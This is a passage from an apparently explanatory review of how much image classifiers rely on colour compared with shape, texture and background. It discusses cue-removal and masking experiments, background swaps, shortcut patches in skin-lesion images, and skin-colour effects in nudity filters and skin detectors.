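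Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern that limited further visual processing. People then chose a category name from a grid or pressed a button marked "not clear". Using names avoided the problem with the icons. A network's answer counted as correct only if the probabilities of all the ImageNet classes in the right category added up to more than 0.5.

The table gives original accuracy and then retained accuracy, both in per cent, for people and seven of the twelve networks.

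| | Original accuracy | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.9 | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet50, basic training | 95.4 | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 93.1 | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| MobileNetV3 | 88.1 | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |
| ConvMixer | 87.4 | 92.0 | 43.7 | 81.5 | 89.1 |
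| EfficientNet | 85.6 | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| Vision transformer | 92.9 | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 93.6 | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

A vision transformer divides the picture into patches and combines information from all of them at every stage, whereas a CNN starts from small neighbourhoods of pixels. CLIP trains a network to match pictures with their captions, here using 400 million pairs.

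People lost almost no accuracy without colour. The basic ResNet50 lost about one in 13 of its correct answers, and MobileNetV3, the smallest network tested, lost one in seven. Removing colour did the least harm for every network except ConvMixer, which lost slightly more accuracy from greyscale than from the coarse shuffle. Across all four tests, CLIP's transformer came closest to people of the twelve networks.

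The two ResNet50s have the same design, so the difference between them comes from training. The modern recipe trains for longer and alters the training images more heavily. It more than doubled the share of accuracy the model kept when local shape was removed, and raised the share kept in greyscale from 92.4% to 94.8%.

Jiang and colleagues rebuilt the set of 800 photographs and tested ten networks. Greyscale was again the least harmful alteration, this time for all ten. With greyscale images, retained accuracy ranged from 87.6% for ResNet50 to 99.1% for DeiT3, a transformer, and averaged 91.5% for the five CNNs and 96.1% for the five transformers. MobileNetV4 retained 95.4%, about ten points more than its predecessor in the earlier test, though the two tests did not use identical networks or photographs.

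### How much the ranking depends on the settings

The results suggest that these networks need colour less than shape or texture, but the accuracy they lose without shape depends heavily on the size of the grid used to shuffle the image. In a supplementary test by Burgert and colleagues, the basic ResNet50 retained 92.1% of its accuracy with a 2 × 2 shuffle, 54.8% with 4 × 4 and 6.9% with 8 × 8. Shuffling the quarters of an image did about as much harm as removing its colour, so anyone who had tested only the 2 × 2 grid would have ranked shape and colour equal.

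The borders between the squares also cause some of the harm. When Burgert and colleagues copied the borders from an 8 × 8 shuffle onto the unshuffled picture, the basic ResNet50 retained only 54.0%. They point out that the borders interrupt the object's contours, and that the full shuffle was more harmful than the borders alone in every comparison.

Jiang and colleagues tried to make the comparison fairer by measuring how much each alteration blurs the differences between categories. They described every picture with a fixed set of handcrafted measurements. Separability is the spread between the categories' averages divided by the spread within categories, and the damage index is:

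damage = 1 − separability of altered pictures / separability of originals

They then compared a blur and a warp that did similar damage by this index. All five CNNs lost more accuracy from the blur, which removes texture, than from the warp, which distorts shape. Burgert and colleagues found the opposite order, but the two studies differed in their operations as well as their matching, since the new study warped pictures instead of shuffling squares.

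Colour wasn't part of the matched comparison, because greyscale conversion comes in only one strength. So colour's low rank could partly reflect how little information greyscale removes from these pictures. Regardless of the ranking, the greyscale result directly measures what a network loses when all chroma is removed.

Greyscale also has the advantage of removing all chroma. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, objects that the operations used to remove shape and texture leave some of each cue behind.

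Kim and colleagues raise a further doubt about the shape and texture results. They applied the same measure to ResNet-50s whose training should have made them favour shape. They found no significant shift in networks trained on pictures with distorted textures, or in networks trained to give similar internal descriptions to altered copies of the same picture. They didn't test colour separately, so their criticism applies more to the comparison of shape and texture than to the greyscale results.

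### Easy pictures and hidden classes

The choice of photographs probably made the networks look more robust. Burgert and colleagues mostly used photographs that a ResNet50 had classified with the greatest confidence, and added some by hand for aeroplanes, knives and ovens. A picture that a network classifies confidently probably contains several good cues, so the network can still classify it correctly when one is removed. The 16 broad categories also make the task easier.

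In their own results on ImageNet's full 1,000 classes, retained accuracy without texture averaged 62%, compared with 79.5% for the basic ResNet50 on the 16 categories. This suggests that the 16-category test overstates how much accuracy remains without texture, and I expect it does the same for colour.

An average over categories can also hide classes for which colour matters a great deal. Ge, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition*, looked for such classes by training a separate network on each cue. They cut each object out of its background and made three versions of it. The shape version kept only the outline and estimated depth, and the texture version was a patchwork of four greyscale squares from the object's surface. For the colour version, they scrambled the picture mathematically to remove its forms but keep its colours.

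They picked three groups of ImageNet classes by intuition, according to which cue seemed most useful, and measured each network's accuracy in per cent.

| Group of classes | Shape network | Texture network | Colour network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen for shape (12) | 90 | 84 | 71 |
| Chosen for texture (14) | 64 | 81 | 65 |
| Chosen for colour (17) | 70 | 73 | 82 |

In the third group, colour was the most useful cue. This was also true for people, who identified 46.5% of the colour versions, 32.3% of the shape versions and 19.7% of the texture versions. Ge and colleagues found that colour also contributed most on a collection of bird photographs, because birds have similar shapes and all have feathers.

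These figures measure how much a network can learn from each cue when trained on that cue alone. An ordinary network may use less of that information. When Burgert and colleagues tested an ordinary ResNet50 on images with shape and texture destroyed, leaving only colour, it lost almost all its accuracy. The scrambling also preserves the balance between coarse and fine detail, so the "colour" network may have learned some texture. That network scored 71% on the shape group, while people looking at the same kind of picture scored 16.8%.

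Burgert and colleagues analysed their ImageNet results class by class. Local shape mattered more than colour in 94.2% of the classes, and texture mattered more than colour in 77.6%, so a few unusual classes do not explain the average ranking.

This is good evidence against the claim that outliers produced the average, but it also confirms that exceptions exist. In about 58 of the 1,000 classes, greyscale did at least as much harm as shuffling the picture on a 6 × 6 grid, and in about 224 it did at least as much as smoothing away the texture. The average is a poor guide for someone who needs to recognise one of those classes.

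The classes given as examples of strong colour reliance are sunglass, tank suit, ladle, coffeepot, chain and tam-tam (a kind of gong). This is surprising, because none has an obviously diagnostic colour, as lemon does. ImageNet also has a "sunglasses" class and a swimsuit class that overlaps with "tank suit", so some of these losses may come from the model switching almost arbitrarily between duplicate labels. The ratio can't distinguish such a switch from a real failure to recognise the object.

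### Missing colour and misleading colour

A network can classify greyscale images well and still misclassify an object shown in the wrong colour. Suppose a network scores each class for shape and colour and picks the class with the highest total. For a yellow school bus, "school bus" scores three for shape and four for colour, while "fire engine" scores two for shape and zero for colour. In greyscale, both colour scores are zero, so the network still picks "school bus", by three to two. If the bus is red, the four colour points go to "fire engine" instead, and the network picks that class by six to three.

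This network would make no mistakes on grey pictures, so its measured reliance on colour would be zero. But when colour and shape conflicted, it would always classify by colour. Jiang and colleagues use the same distinction to argue that the texture preference found in the conflict test need not contradict the losses found by removing cues.

Kayyam replies that swapping cues and removing them give the same result when the pictures are simple enough. He trained small networks to tell striped squares from dotted circles, which can be told apart by shape or texture alone. When he swapped the textures, the networks classified the pictures by texture, and they also did better with texture alone than with shape alone. The two methods may still disagree on photographs, where the cues are harder to separate and rarely equally informative.

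The main experiment tested colour only by removing it. In further tests on collections of everyday photographs, Burgert and colleagues used channel shuffle, which supplies wrong colours, and got broadly the same pattern as with greyscale. This is some evidence that wrong colours aren't much worse than no colour on average, but networks can still fail on particular classes. After a channel swap, VGG16 failed on more than nine in ten of the school buses it had recognised before. A high greyscale score is therefore weak evidence that a network will recognise a bus in the wrong colour.

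### Satellite and medical images

How much colour matters also depends on the kind of image. Burgert and colleagues compared everyday photographs with satellite and aerial images and with medical images. They used ResNet50 throughout and subtracted chance from the scores. On photographs, shuffling did the most harm, while greyscale did little to networks pretrained on ImageNet. Smoothing the texture did much more harm on satellite and aerial images than on photographs, and greyscale also caused clear losses there. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour than those trained on photographs, although the datasets varied widely.

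Part of this contrast comes from training. The satellite and medical networks in the main comparison were trained from scratch, and photograph networks trained that way were also more sensitive to losing colour. When satellite networks started from ImageNet weights, their losses from removing texture or colour shrank by up to 20%, while their losses from shuffling grew by up to 7%. The general pattern still held in both fields.

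The improvement helps to show whether the satellite networks relied on colour too much. If the same design keeps more accuracy on grey images after a change of training, those images must contain other evidence that the first network underused. Colour is also a risky guide to land use, because a field may be green in spring and straw-coloured after the harvest but is farmland in both. These tests did not compare seasons, so they can't show how often such a change would cause a mistake.

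The case for using colour is stronger in medicine. Four of the five medical collections contained colour images, of stained tissue, blood cells, skin lesions and retinas, while the fifth contained greyscale chest X-rays. Laboratories dye tissue so that its parts take on different colours, and converting the images to greyscale removes much of that contrast. Burgert and colleagues cite a warning by Lucieri and colleagues, who studied skin lesions, that making medical networks rely more on shape may be counterproductive.

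The greyscale losses on these collections need careful interpretation because they are measured as a share of the network's accuracy above guessing. The network classified 98.5% of the original blood cell images correctly, but only 57.5% of the retinal images. With eight types of blood cell and five grades of retinal disease, guessing would give 12.5% and 20%, so a drop of five percentage points would count as a 6% loss on blood cells and a 13% loss on retinas. On skin lesions the network got 79.1% of the images right but averaged only 54.4% across the types of lesion, so it was much worse at the rarer ones even in full colour.

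A large drop in performance on greyscale images doesn't show which colours the network used. It could be relying on the brown of a mole, which a dermatologist would want, or on the tint of a particular clinic's camera, or on the coloured patches that appear beside some lesions. Greyscale removes all of these. Shuffling the colour channels reduced the skin-lesion network's performance more than greyscale did, but that result is hard to interpret, because a shuffled image may show a green or blue mole, and nobody can say what the right diagnosis would be.

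To find over-reliance, the experimenter has to change a colour that has no bearing on the diagnosis. For instance, two laboratories may dye slices of the same tumour slightly different shades of pink and purple. A network that gives the two slides different diagnoses is relying on an irrelevant difference in shade, even if it is right to use other information from the dye.

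## Masking or replacing the object and its background

Experimenters can use region masks to test an object and its background separately. The hard part is choosing what to put in the changed region, because a network's input must have a value for every pixel.

### How a mask works

The experimenter applies this formula to every pixel, separately for red, green and blue:

altered image = mask × original + (1 − mask) × filler

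The original pixel stays where the mask is 1, and the filler replaces it where the mask is 0. If the mask is 1 on the bus and 0 elsewhere, and the filler is a mid-grey of (128, 128, 128), the bus keeps its yellow of (240, 190, 30) while a sky pixel of (110, 170, 230) turns grey. Swapping the ones and zeros hides the bus and keeps the sky. Along a soft edge, the mask can take values between 0 and 1. At 0.5, the bus pixel becomes (184, 159, 79), a duller yellow.

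If the network still classifies the image as "school bus" when only the bus is left, it didn't need the background. If it gives the same answer when only the road and sky are left, the background was enough by itself. Neither result shows much about colour, because hiding a region also removes its shape and texture. Using a greyscale copy of the same photograph as the filler avoids this. Setting the mask to 0 on the bus then removes its yellow but keeps its windows and outline, as Wagner and colleagues' masks could also do.

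### What the filler adds

Many studies fill the masked area with a plain colour such as black. People see this area as a gap in the picture, but a network processes it like any other part.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out increasing numbers of 16 × 16 pixel squares in 10,000 ImageNet photographs and recorded the predictions of a ResNet-50. When half of each picture was hidden, the predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The predictions changed quickly even when the squares covered the least relevant parts first. Once a quarter of the picture was black, the new predictions were largely unrelated to the object. Scattered black squares look somewhat like a crossword, so the network was probably classifying the squares themselves.

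Jain and colleagues also tried filling the masked area with the average colour of the dataset, one random colour per picture and a random colour for every pixel, and got much the same results as with black. Using a blurred copy of the photograph caused fewer problems, but they could still roughly tell what some entirely blurred pictures showed. Blur is an especially poor choice for a colour test because it keeps the colour, so a blurred school bus is still yellow.

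Inpainting uses an image generator to fill the hole with something more realistic, but the filler then depends on what the generator has learned. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that recognises huskies by the snow around them. If the experimenter masks the snow, the generator paints more snow and the network's answer stays the same, so the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the background didn't matter.

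Picard and colleagues also compared eleven simpler fillers, including noise, average colours and shuffled pixels. They measured how much each filler lowered the network's class scores and how far it moved the network's internal representation of the picture from those of the training data. The fillers that removed more information also moved pictures further from the training data, and none did well on both measures. A ResNet50 shown pictures made only of filler assigned a class to most of them with high confidence.

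A mistake caused by the filler can be serious in medicine. In an example from Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, a vision transformer correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. After they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, it answered "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. They measure this bias by comparing how often the network gives each answer before and after masking:

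bias = sum over classes of: share after × log(share after / share before)

The bias is zero if the share of each answer stays the same after masking. Suppose a network answers "tumour" for 50% of a set of scans, but for only 20% once they are masked. The bias is then 0.2 × log(0.2 / 0.5) + 0.8 × log(0.8 / 0.5), or about 0.19 with natural logarithms. This figure is evidence of a problem with the filler only if the masks leave the tumours visible, because hiding them should make "healthy" more common anyway.

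Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and placed them on black, white and noise backgrounds. Accuracy varied little between these backgrounds in any of their 35 networks. The shape of the mask probably explains why this differs from the earlier result. A whole object surrounded by one plain area looks like a studio photograph, whereas masking dozens of separate squares makes an image look like a puzzle. Consistent with this, Jain and colleagues found less bias with very large squares. Similar accuracy across the three backgrounds doesn't show that they are harmless, because all three put a sharp edge around the object.

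Vision transformers can be tested without fillers, because the experimenter can leave out some of the patches. Jain and colleagues found that a small vision transformer tested this way mostly kept its original answer or gave a related one. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows examples that such networks classify correctly with patches left out, but that a ResNet-50 misclassifies when the same areas contain filler. However, the patches are square, so they can't follow the outline of a bus, and leaving them out removes shape and texture along with colour.

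The choice of filler can change which network looks best. In a test on maps of silicon wafers, *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) reports that a vision transformer lost first place to a ResNet-based network when a blurred filler replaced zeros. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) found that results on medical images also depended on the filler, with no clear rule for choosing one. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its scores over black, average-colour and blurred fillers. Averaging is less arbitrary than choosing one filler, but separate scores would be more useful because they would show whether the conclusion depends on the filler.

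### Exchanging backgrounds

Another solution is to replace the background with one from a different photograph. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) did this with ImageNet-9, a set of ImageNet photographs grouped into nine broad classes: dogs, birds, vehicles, reptiles, carnivores, insects, instruments, primates and fish. They cut out the objects with a program and removed the worst cut-outs from the test set by hand.

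To remove the object from an image, they filled its bounding box (the rectangle drawn around it) with repeated copies of a strip taken from outside the box. They avoided inpainting because a generator might have learned to paint an insect in the middle of a flower.

The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of two ResNet-50s, one trained on all of ImageNet and the other only on pictures in the nine classes. Random guessing would be right about 11% of the time.

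| Version | Object | Background | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on nine classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| Mixed-Same | Unchanged | From the same class | 82.3 | 89.9 |
| Mixed-Rand | Unchanged | From a random class | 76.3 | 75.6 |
| Only-BG-T | Tiled over | Unchanged | 17.8 | 43.6 |

The most useful comparison is between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand. Both contain a pasted object, so the difference in accuracy between them mainly reflects whether the new background suits the object's class. This background gap, as Xiao and colleagues call it, was 6.0 percentage points for the first ResNet-50 and 14.3 for the second. Across all the networks they tested, it ranged from 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and from 13 to 22 after training on the nine classes. In their tests, ImageNet's finer classes and larger number of pictures explained little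 of the difference between the two ranges.

The first network scored 19.9 points lower on Mixed-Rand than on the original photographs, but only 6.0 points lower than on Mixed-Same, where the background still came from the right class. Rough edges and other side effects of cutting and pasting probably account for much of the 13.9-point drop from the original photographs to Mixed-Same.

Xiao and colleagues report that a network needed the background to classify about 35% of the pictures correctly. They counted a picture if the network classified the original correctly and the Mixed-Rand version incorrectly, so some of these failures may come from the pasting. They also found that for 87.5% of objects, at least one background made a network predict the background's class. This figure is a worst case over many backgrounds, like Hosseini and Poovendran's result for hue changes. The most effective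 insect background had this effect on 52% of the objects that weren't insects.

Training can reduce a network's dependence on backgrounds. A network trained on Mixed-Rand pictures, where the background gives no information about the class, scored 17.3 points higher on Mixed-Rand than one trained on the original photographs. It did somewhat worse on the original photographs, and on backgrounds alone it scored 15%, barely above guessing.

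The shape of a mask can also reveal the object's class, since a bird blacked out along its outline is still recognisable as a bird. *Learning from Memory* (2024) reports that iBOT, a vision transformer trained without labels, classified 54.7% of ImageNet-9 pictures correctly when the object's exact outline was blacked out, but only 17.6% when the whole bounding box was. The box also covers more of the background, so the silhouette may not account for the entire difference. The box is still the better mask for measuring how much a background reveals, because a score obtained with silhouettes partly measures shape.

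### Backgrounds and newer networks

Newer networks still depend on backgrounds. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) compares three vision transformers, each trained on captioned pictures with a different method. With a simple classifier trained on the original ImageNet-9 pictures, they scored 96% to 97% on the originals, 89% to 91% on Mixed-Same and 77% to 80% on Mixed-Rand. Their background gaps were between 11.1 and 12.1 points. The fairest comparison from 2020 is the ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes, which had a gap of 14.3 points, so the gap had shrunk only slightly in six years.

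More advanced pre-training doesn't reliably help either. In *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025), networks built on DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, had larger gaps than standard networks trained only on ImageNet. A design that automatically finds the object's region and masks out the rest reduced the gap to 2.4 points.

Bersch and colleagues used a graded scale of how well an object fits its background, instead of comparing only matching and random backgrounds. They took 1,137 backgrounds and pasted in objects from classes increasingly unlike the original object's class. They measured the difference between two classes by comparing the weights that ten trained networks use to recognise them. Accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points from the most similar to the least similar combinations, depending on the network. The decline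 appeared in all 35 networks, including CLIP, and remained after they controlled for the object's size and position.

Six representative networks averaged 13.3% accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes when given only the background, with the object removed and the hole inpainted. Guessing would give 0.1%. About a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the right one. The inpainting may account for some of these results, for the reason Xiao and colleagues gave, although people supervised it.

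None of these experiments isolates colour. Moving a fish from the sea to a meadow replaces blue with green, but it also replaces waves with grass and takes the fish out of its usual habitat. A network that ignored colour could therefore still have a large background gap.

### Objects that match their background

In *ColorSense*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied foreground and background colour without altering the pictures. Annotators labelled the dominant colour of the object and of the background in all 50,000 photographs of ImageNet's validation set, choosing from red, green, blue, grey, brown, black, white and "others". If an object had several colours, they picked the one that covered the most area.

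Chiu and colleagues then sorted the photographs into three groups. "Hard" pictures have the same colour label for object and background, such as a green frog on a green leaf. "Easy" pictures have colour pairs that pass the minimum contrast score in the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, a set of rules for making websites readable. The rest are "Medium".

Nearly every kind of network did best on the Easy pictures and worst on the Hard ones. The average gap between the best and worst groups was 3.1 percentage points for ResNets, 2.5 for vision transformers and 2.2 for ConvNeXt, a more recent CNN. Larger networks had about the same gaps as smaller ones, and heavier data augmentation reduced the gaps by only 0.58 points on average. The gaps were larger for land vehicles, from 3.4 points for ConvNeXt to 6.9 for vision transformers. Part of that increase could be due to chance. There are fewer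 vehicle pictures, so each score is noisier, and noise tends to widen the gap between the highest and lowest of three scores.

It is less clear that colour causes these gaps. The web guidelines' contrast score depends only on luminance, so pure red on pure green scores about 2.9, well short of the 4.5 required for ordinary text, despite the large difference in hue. The Easy group therefore consists of pictures in which the object is much lighter or darker than its background, a difference that a greyscale copy would preserve. When Chiu and colleagues converted the pictures to greyscale, the gap shrank but didn't disappear. This is good evidence that chroma contributes to the gap, but the rest of it must have another cause.

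They also repeated the comparison on pictures with similar average brightness, and the gap remained. ResNet50's accuracy was 73.6% on Hard pictures and 77.9% on Easy ones. They took this as a sign that differences in chroma play a major role. But this check doesn't control for the brightness contrast between object and background, because a picture of a white dog on black can have the same average brightness as one of a grey dog on grey.

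The groups also contain photographs of different things. Camouflaged animals are likely to be in the Hard group, and they may be difficult for reasons other than colour, such as being partly hidden by leaves. To rule this out, the experimenter has to change the colours within a single photograph.

### Coloured patches beside skin lesions

A change to one small region is easier to interpret, particularly if that region is irrelevant to the correct answer. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, found such a region in a public archive of skin photographs. Of 19,298 pictures of benign lesions, 8,973 included an oval coloured patch, which photographers use to calibrate colour. None of the 2,506 pictures of malignant lesions had one, so a network could learn to treat the patch as a sign that a lesion is benign.

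They trained a VGG16 on these pictures and classified a picture as "malignant" whenever the model assigned that class a probability of at least 0.4. They then altered the test pictures in two ways.

The researchers first removed the patches from the benign pictures and used a generator to fill the gaps with skin. The generator had been trained only on pictures without patches, so it had not learned to paint them. The masks were slightly too small at first, so the researchers widened them, because a leftover rim of colour could have led the generator to rebuild the patch. After the removal, 21.1% of the diagnoses changed from benign to malignant, and the network's accuracy on these pictures fell from 99.9% to 78.8%.

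They then inserted patches into 361 malignant pictures, excluding any where the patch would have overlapped the lesion. This time 69.5% of the diagnoses changed, all or nearly all from malignant to benign. The network recognised 88.6% of these cancers without the patch and 19.1% with it.

Two checks support this result. Painting artificial skin over random areas of pictures without patches barely changed the network's overall performance, so the painting itself wasn't the main problem. The inserted patches might also have covered skin that was useful for the diagnosis, so Nauta and colleagues painted artificial skin over the same areas of the malignant pictures. The network's probabilities then stayed much closer to those for the original pictures than they did with the patches.

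Ordinary test scores had not revealed the problem. The network correctly classified 75.0% of all benign test pictures, but only 53.7% of those that had never contained a patch. The patches may not explain the whole difference, because the pictures with patches seem to have been easier to begin with. The network still classified 78.8% of them correctly after the patches were removed.

Nauta and colleagues also trained a second network after painting over the patches in the training pictures. Removing patches from the test pictures changed only 0.6% of its diagnoses, but inserting them still changed 33.5%. The second network couldn't have learned to associate patches with benign diagnoses, because its training pictures showed no patches. Nauta and colleagues suggest that it failed because the patches were unfamiliar. If so, unfamiliarity may also have contributed to some of the first network's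 mistakes, although patches were common in its benign training pictures.

The experiment is strong evidence that the first network used the patches as a shortcut, but it doesn't show whether the network relied on their colour. It could instead have relied on their smooth oval outline, which was unlike anything else on skin. Inserting grey patches of the same shape and lightness would distinguish the two explanations. If grey patches changed just as many diagnoses, the network was using the outline.

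### Changing object and background colour separately

The same idea can isolate colour in photographs of ordinary objects. The experimenter makes four versions of each photograph, combining a natural or altered object colour with a natural or altered background colour. With a mask that is 1 on the object, the formula is:

altered image = mask × object version + (1 − mask) × background version

Each version is either the original photograph or a recoloured copy of it, so shapes, textures and outlines stay the same. The recolouring should also leave lightness unchanged, for example by altering only the two colour scales in CIELAB. This isn't always possible with strong colours, because a screen can't display a vivid blue as light as a school-bus yellow. The experimenter then has to choose a paler blue or a different colour.

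The next table shows how three imaginary networks might perform. All the accuracies are invented, and they are in per cent.

| Invented example | Both natural | Object altered | Background altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 90 | 60 | 86 | 56 |
| Network B | 90 | 80 | 80 | 40 |
| Network C | 90 | 65 | 65 | 85 |

The main effect of object colour is the average drop in accuracy from altering the object, across both backgrounds. For network A, altering the object lowers accuracy by 30 points on the natural background (90 − 60) and by 30 on the altered one (86 − 56), so the main effect is 30 points. Altering the background lowers accuracy by 4 points with the natural object (90 − 86) and by 4 with the altered one (60 − 56), so the main effect of background colour is 4 points. Network A therefore relies on object colour and hardly at all on background colour.

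The interaction measures whether one change alters the effect of the other:

interaction = (background altered − both altered) − (both natural − object altered)

For network A, the interaction is 30 − 30 = 0. For network B, altering the object lowers accuracy by 10 points on a natural background but by 40 on an altered one, so the interaction is 30. Network B needs little more than the natural colour of either the object or the background, and it fails badly only when both are altered. Its two main effects are both 25, but that average hides the difference between the 10-point and 40-point losses. The experimenter should therefore always report the four accuracies as well.

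Network C loses 25 points when the colour of either region changes alone, but recovers most of them when both change. Its main effects are therefore only 2.5 points each, despite its sensitivity to colour, and the interaction is −45. This could happen if the experimenter shifted both regions' hues by the same angle and the network relied on the difference in colour between object and background. It could also happen if any mismatch in colour made the picture look unnatural. Recolouring a part of the background as large as the object would help to distinguish these explanations, because it creates a mismatch without changing the object.

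Recolouring the whole picture compares only the first and last columns. It would show drops of 34, 50 and 5 points for the three networks, but not where the colour cue was, and network C would seem almost unaffected by colour.

If changing the background's colour lowers a model's accuracy, that is nearly always a sign of over-reliance on colour. A drop caused by changing the object's own colour may be reasonable, because colour helps identify some objects, such as ripe tomatoes.

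Nauta and colleagues found that the masks need to be accurate. A thin yellow rim around a blue bus, or a yellow reflection on a wet road, could still reveal the original colour. All four versions should also come from the same photographs, so that differences in difficulty cancel out. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) applies this principle to ImageNet-9 by pairing Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand pictures only if they contain the same cut-out object in the same position.

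Measuring an interaction also takes more photographs than measuring a main effect. With 100 photographs, an accuracy of about 80% has a standard error of 4 points. The interaction combines four such figures, so its standard error would be about 8 points if they were independent. Using the same photographs in all four versions usually reduces the error, but a 5-point interaction in a test of this size could still easily be due to chance.

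## Skin and clothing colour in pictures of people

Models can use the colour of people's skin and clothing as a cue, although the right answer usually depends on neither. For example, changing a coat does not change a person's identity, and the sitter's skin colour does not affect whether a portrait is harmless.

### Counting skin-coloured pixels

Early nudity filters used skin colour by design. They found the skin-coloured pixels in a picture and judged it by the share of its area those pixels covered (Riccio, Curto and colleagues, 2024, *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*).

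Khan, Maqsood and colleagues (2012), in *Skin-Color Based Videos Categorization*, built such a filter for video websites. It learned from sample pixels which mixtures of red, green and blue were likely to be skin. It then rechecked every detected pixel in YCbCr, a colour system that stores brightness separately from two measures of colour. The program labelled a video "large-skin" if skin covered more than 15% of it, "partial-skin" if skin covered between 3% and 15%, and "no-skin" if skin covered less than 3%.

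The program labelled 28 of 30 test videos correctly. It got a desert scene with no visible skin wrong because it classified the sand as skin, reporting 19.1% skin. It also mislabelled a partial-skin video that included a woman in pink clothes and a pig, reporting 16.6%. A different threshold would not have solved the problem, because four of the eleven videos that showed a lot of skin scored lower than the desert.

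Even perfect skin detection would leave many false alarms. *A Novel Nudity Detection Algorithm for Web and Mobile Application Development* (2020) points out that skin-percentage filters mistake close-ups of faces for nudes. Riccio and colleagues add that the same happens with people in bikinis, especially those with larger bodies, whose skin fills more of the picture.

### Filters that learn from examples

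Neural networks replaced these rules. Of the three filters that Riccio and colleagues tested, NudeNet and OpenNSFW2 use a ResNet50, and the one from the dating app Bumble uses an EfficientNet. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) checks generated images with a newer filter, a vision transformer trained on 100,000 pictures to sort images into four levels of explicitness. *UnsafeBench* (2024) compares five conventional safety classifiers with three built on vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text.

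Networks that detect explicit pictures could learn to rely on skin colour, since such pictures usually contain a lot of skin. The best available evidence comes from *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024), which examined three common filters for "not safe for work" (NSFW) images. The filters wrongly flagged women more often than men, even in pictures of everyday activities. They also tended to make more mistakes on people with lighter skin and on younger people.

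More mistakes on lighter skin would be consistent with a filter that treats light skin colours as a sign of nudity, but the lighter-skinned people may also have worn different clothes or posed in different places. The tests by Riccio and colleagues don't settle the question either, because they ran their three filters only on artworks in their original colours. The filters flagged between 21.5% and 47.9% of 143 artworks that social media platforms had censored.

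A direct test would rerun a filter on greyscale copies of the harmless pictures it flags, and on copies with only the skin recoloured. The test should also include explicit pictures, because a filter that depends on skin colour would miss many of them in greyscale. No such test of current filters seems to have been published, so it is unclear how much they depend on skin colour.

It is at least possible to measure exposed skin without a colour rule. *Bias at the End of the Score* uses a program that divides a person into body skin, face skin, clothing and hair, and then calculates:

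skin exposure = body skin / (body skin + face skin + clothing + hair)

A portrait that is 60% face, 20% hair and 20% clothing scores zero, whereas a skin-pixel filter would give it 60%. However, the program that finds the body parts is a trained model and may have learned to find skin by its colour.

### Skin detectors in greyscale

Some skin detectors have learned to rely on colour. In *Color Invariant Skin Segmentation*, Xu, Sarkar and Abbott (2022) trained two networks to mark every skin pixel in a photograph. They scored each network by dividing the area that both it and human annotators marked as skin by the area that either marked, so a perfect match scores 100%.

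They trained each network twice, once on ordinary photographs and once with recoloured copies added. They made the copies by rotating the hue in steps of 60°, reducing the saturation in steps down to zero, or darkening the picture. The table gives the percentage overlap on the test photographs.

| Network | Ordinary training: colour | Ordinary training: grey | With recoloured copies: colour | With recoloured copies: grey |
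|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 80.8 | 0.6 | 83.4 | 69.4 |
| FCN | 79.6 | 47.1 | 81.6 | 77.2 |

After ordinary training, the U-Net found almost no skin in greyscale photographs. People can easily see skin in black-and-white photographs, so this is clear over-reliance on colour. The FCN did much better, perhaps because it started from weights learned on a large general collection, while the U-Net started from scratch. Singh and colleagues found a similar benefit from such weights in their greyscale tests. But the two models also differ in design, so the starting weights may not fully explain the difference in results.

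Training with recoloured copies recovered most of the lost accuracy without lowering accuracy on colour pictures. But the greyscale test was easier for these networks because their training included grey copies (zero saturation). On twenty photographs with neon lighting or strong artificial filters, the FCN's overlap rose from 12.1% to 64.9%, but the U-Net's rose only from 11.8% to 35.9%.

Xu and colleagues also broke down the results by Fitzpatrick skin type, dermatologists' six-step scale of how skin reacts to sunlight, from I (palest) to VI (darkest). An older method based on pixel colours overlapped with the annotations by 61.2% for type II but only 30.6% for type VI. The ordinary U-Net scored 81.1% and 73.5% for the same types, so learning from examples had already narrowed the gap considerably. Adding recoloured copies to reduce the U-Net's reliance on colour raised its score for type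 VI to 75.5%, but lowered it for type V from 85.2% to 80.8%.

### Lightening faces for a gender classifier

The best-known claim about skin colour in computer vision comes from *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess gender from a photograph of a face. They used photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three programs were much less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned women or for men.

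That comparison couldn't show whether skin colour was the cause, because the darker-skinned women were mostly of African descent and may also have differed from the lighter-skinned women in facial structure, hairstyle and make-up. In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) tried to isolate the effect of skin colour by changing it within each photograph.

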